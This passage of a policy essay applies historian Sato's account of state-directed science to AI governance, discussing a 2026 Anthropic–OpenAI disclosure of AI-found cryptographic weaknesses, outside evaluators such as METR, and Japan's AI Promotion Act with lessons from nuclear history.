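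The reply is weaker for the early Cold War. Sato's claim that giant systems were then the mainstream of science and technology is his own judgement. They were the mainstream of what the American government funded. Edgerton points out that most scientists and engineers have always worked mainly on operating and maintaining things, and few of them would appear in a history of Apollo and the atomic bomb.

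Sato comes closer to Edgerton when he writes about risk, because a historian who wants to explain why the public stopped taking experts at their word has to study technologies long after they were new. A reactor can endanger people for as long as it runs, and the oldest one at Fukushima Daiichi had been running for forty years when the tsunami struck. Chemical regulators also have to assess substances that factories have used for decades.

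## What the account implies for governing AI

Sato's book came out more than three years before ChatGPT, and little in the public descriptions of it suggests that AI was central. The publisher's summary mentions AI as one of two fields that had advanced very fast. The National Diet Library lists two headings for Sato's introduction, and neither mentions AI.

The heading closest to AI is the one on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" as an analogy. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase with a 2016 book of that name. The magazine Down To Earth identifies the new element as "cyber-physical systems", which are machines that computers control through sensors and networks. AI usually ranks high among the technologies involved. Earlier industrial revolutions destroyed some trades but eventually made countries richer, so the analogy leads people to expect the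 same from this one and governments to worry about industrialising late. Sato's history suggests one reason to think the comparison is rough, though he may not have had it in mind. Mine and mill owners bought steam engines because the engines were profitable, whereas governments supported computers and networks for years before there was much of a market.

Sato has apparently written little about AI since. Niigata University's list of his work, which runs to December 2025, has no title that mentions AI. The closest are about data, such as a June 2019 conference talk on using data to manage risks in food, medicines, earthquakes and the climate, and a 2021 article on mathematical models in Japan's Covid advice. In February 2019 he also wrote a piece in English on Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a society that merges the online and physical worlds. The government counts it as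 the fifth in a sequence, after societies based on hunting, farming, industry and information, much as Schwab numbers his. Any lesson for governing AI therefore has to be inferred from Sato's book.

Sato writes in his research profile that he pays attention to national governments because they strongly affect the direction of science and technology. This gives some support for applying his account to AI governance. AI is a hard test of his claim, though, because private companies have built the most capable systems.

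### Who directs the research?

In December 2026 two of those companies disclosed that some of the cryptography protecting the internet was weaker than its users had believed. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government mentioned the findings publicly on 2 December, three days before the companies did.

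In the early Cold War, as Sato describes it, the armed forces would probably have set this problem, paid for the work and kept the answer. Here the companies chose to test their models' cryptographic abilities, and the government became involved once there was a result. The companies supported its call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. They also brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, from a date that had been several years away. The US government helped to decide what the public learned and what happened next, though it did not direct the research. This fits the distinction between influence and control that helps to reconcile Sato's statements about the state.

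The remedy came from a public agency and an open international network of cryptographers. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, invited cryptographers around the world to propose post-quantum methods. It let them attack one another's proposals and published the first standards in 2024. They had therefore prepared a defence before private companies found the danger. Sato's history helps here by drawing attention to the slow, publicly funded work behind a sudden private discovery.

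The history of cryptography also gives a reason to doubt that secrecy will last. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, and the agency kept it secret. Within a few years, American academics independently invented it and published it. If two AI companies can separately find the same kind of weakness within months, a third may do so as well. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this, since they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and an understanding between the US government and two American companies doesn't bind laboratories elsewhere.

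Sato's scheme is less useful for describing the companies themselves. The few firms with the most capable AI models each run their research centrally, much as NASA ran Apollo, but they answer to investors and customers, and they compete. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls their joint statement rare. The firms are not open networks either, because they restrict access to their findings and withhold their methods. Anyone who expects them to fit one of Sato's two arrangements will misjudge what a government can do. A government can direct a contractor by changing the contract and shape a network of universities through grants, but neither method works well on a company that raises its own money.

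Thomas Hughes's electricity companies are probably a better precedent. They were private and concentrated, and governments controlled them mainly through law, by licensing them and limiting their prices. But this comparison also has limits, because AI companies sell across borders and change their models often. A power company usually served one territory and sold a product that hardly changed, so its regulator had time to learn the business. In the cryptography case, the government didn't need a regulator's powers because the companies wanted much the same thing. Their statement describes consultation, so it is unclear who would have made the final decision if the companies and the government had disagreed.

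### Who checks the companies?

The companies also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Few outsiders can check this, since the companies have published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. Anthropic had been much more open in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe, and other cryptographers could test the work. The danger was greater in December, and the companies published correspondingly less for outsiders to check.

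This looks like a partial return to the reliance on experts' authority that Sato finds in the early Cold War. The companies had a good reason for it, because a published method would help attackers. But when knowledge is dangerous, trust can again come to depend on authority rather than evidence, and the public then relies most on the experts' word where an error would do the most harm.

Outside evaluators are one response to this difficulty. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

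Sato's account suggests that such access might earn more trust than a company's own assurances because the public can see that someone other than the manufacturer has run the tests. The redactions weaken this benefit but don't remove it. Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluators to object if the company cuts something important, which is still better than trusting the company alone. A delay may matter more, because a report that appears after a model's release can inform the public but can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

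Scientists' early warnings had little effect on Japan's nuclear policy, which shows the limits of expertise without power. An evaluator inside an AI company could end up in the same position, with good evidence that nobody is obliged to act on. At the science-policy interface that Sato studies, evaluators produce evidence, but someone else has to bring it into a public decision. Evaluators also need the companies' permission to work, whereas a chemicals regulator can demand data by law.

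In other respects, reactors and chemicals are poor guides to AI. A chemical stays the same for decades, which gave regulators time to agree on how to assess one from incomplete evidence. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps. A new AI model has no such record, and its makers may replace it before anyone has compiled one. Anthropic and OpenAI write that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This standard is attractive for AI too, and evaluators already try to make models misbehave, but a model may have a successor after six months of such attempts, whereas a cipher can survive twenty years of attacks unchanged.

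### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed its first law specifically about AI on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The law is the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint for regulation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, Japan aims to be the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

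Under Article 3, the government aims to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan and to make the country's AI industries more competitive internationally. It expects AI to make public offices and businesses more efficient and to create new industries, and it considers AI important for national security. Japanese legislators thus put into one paragraph several purposes that Sato assigns to different periods, which supports treating his currents as layers. They also tied the law to the 1995 basic law on science and technology, whose title now includes "innovation".

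The Act's duties are mostly light. Universities and research institutes are to "endeavor" to develop AI, spread their results and train people, and governments must respect researchers' independence. Businesses are to endeavor to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with the government's measures, the firmest duty the Act places on them. Citizens are to try to take more interest in AI, understand it better and cooperate with government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, reports that discussions in parliament made clear that the law should apply to foreign companies as well. But the law contains no penalties, so a foreign company that declined to cooperate would risk little under it.

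Nakayama (2025) writes in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* ("Trends and essential problems in Japan's science and technology law and policy on AI") that the government made the law both to respond to worries about AI's risks and to promote AI further. Article 3 lists the risks as crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's daily lives and rights. In response, the government is to issue guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16 it must also analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, consider what to do about them, and give developers and users guidance and advice. The same article counts this analysis among the studies "contributing to promotion" of AI, so the law treats risk largely as a possible obstacle to promotion.

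The plan made under the Act follows the same priorities. Article 18 requires it to cover the basic policy for promoting AI, the measures the government should take, and anything else needed to carry them out. The plan must build on the law's basic measures, which include the guidelines and the study of harms, but it does not need a separate heading for risk. The prime minister chairs the headquarters that drafts the plan, the other ministers are its members, and the cabinet approves the plan. The headquarters may ask anyone for help, but the law does not guarantee outside experts a seat.

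A defender of the law could reply that Japan already has statutes on crime, privacy and copyright, with penalties. A light law also suits a technology whose harms legislators can't yet list, and the government has to review the law to take account of social and economic change. These points are reasonable, and "faith", Sato's word for governments' pursuit of innovation, may be too harsh for AI. Ministries can already see what many AI systems do, whereas much innovation policy funds things that do not yet exist.

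His history is more useful on the danger of having the same body promote and regulate a technology. Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, the government set up a separate regulator because people doubted that officials could be strict with an industry their own ministry wanted to expand. The AI headquarters has a similar conflict of interest, since the ministers who must make AI succeed also decide how seriously to take reports of harm. The conflict is milder for now because the law gives them few powers to misuse, but it would become more serious if a review led parliament to add binding rules.

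### Nuclear history as a guide

The historian Masahiro Inohana makes a more direct case for using nuclear history to think about AI. In a 2025 interview, *A historical perspective on science, technology, and society*, he asks whether Japan should keep promoting nuclear power and whether people should embrace AI without question. He thinks it helps to ask why and under what conditions Japan chose nuclear power, and whether those conditions still hold.

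He explains what followed using Hughes's idea of "technological momentum", which holds that a system with enough support tends to keep growing even against opposition. In the 1950s Japan passed a basic law on atomic energy, signed agreements to import technology and radioactive materials, and founded a research institute. Universities set up courses in nuclear engineering, and power companies began building plants. Each step gave more people a reason to continue, and the system survived the protests and the Fukushima accident.

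The resemblance to the AI law is quite close, though Inohana does not make the comparison himself. The government has again passed a basic law and promised training and international cooperation. It will also help researchers and businesses share large computing facilities. If momentum builds in the same way, Japan should ask hard questions early, before many organisations depend on the answer. The review that the law requires would be a good time to ask Inohana's questions about the original reasons and how conditions have changed.

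But Japan's nuclear system got its momentum from a coalition of Japanese politicians, officials, companies and scientists, who could in principle have stopped supporting it. Much of AI's momentum comes from American and Chinese companies, and would continue if Japan withdrew its support. The nuclear case is therefore more useful for deciding how much Japan should depend on AI than for deciding whether the world should build it.

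Inohana is cautious about such lessons. He says that historical research cannot give exact answers to today's problems, and that Hughes's theory explains how systems grow but includes little about how they decline. Partly for that reason, he has turned to studying the decommissioning of nuclear plants. The Act has a similar gap. Under Article 4, the national government is to promote the use of AI in its own offices, but the law has no provision for how an office would stop using a system it had come to rely on.
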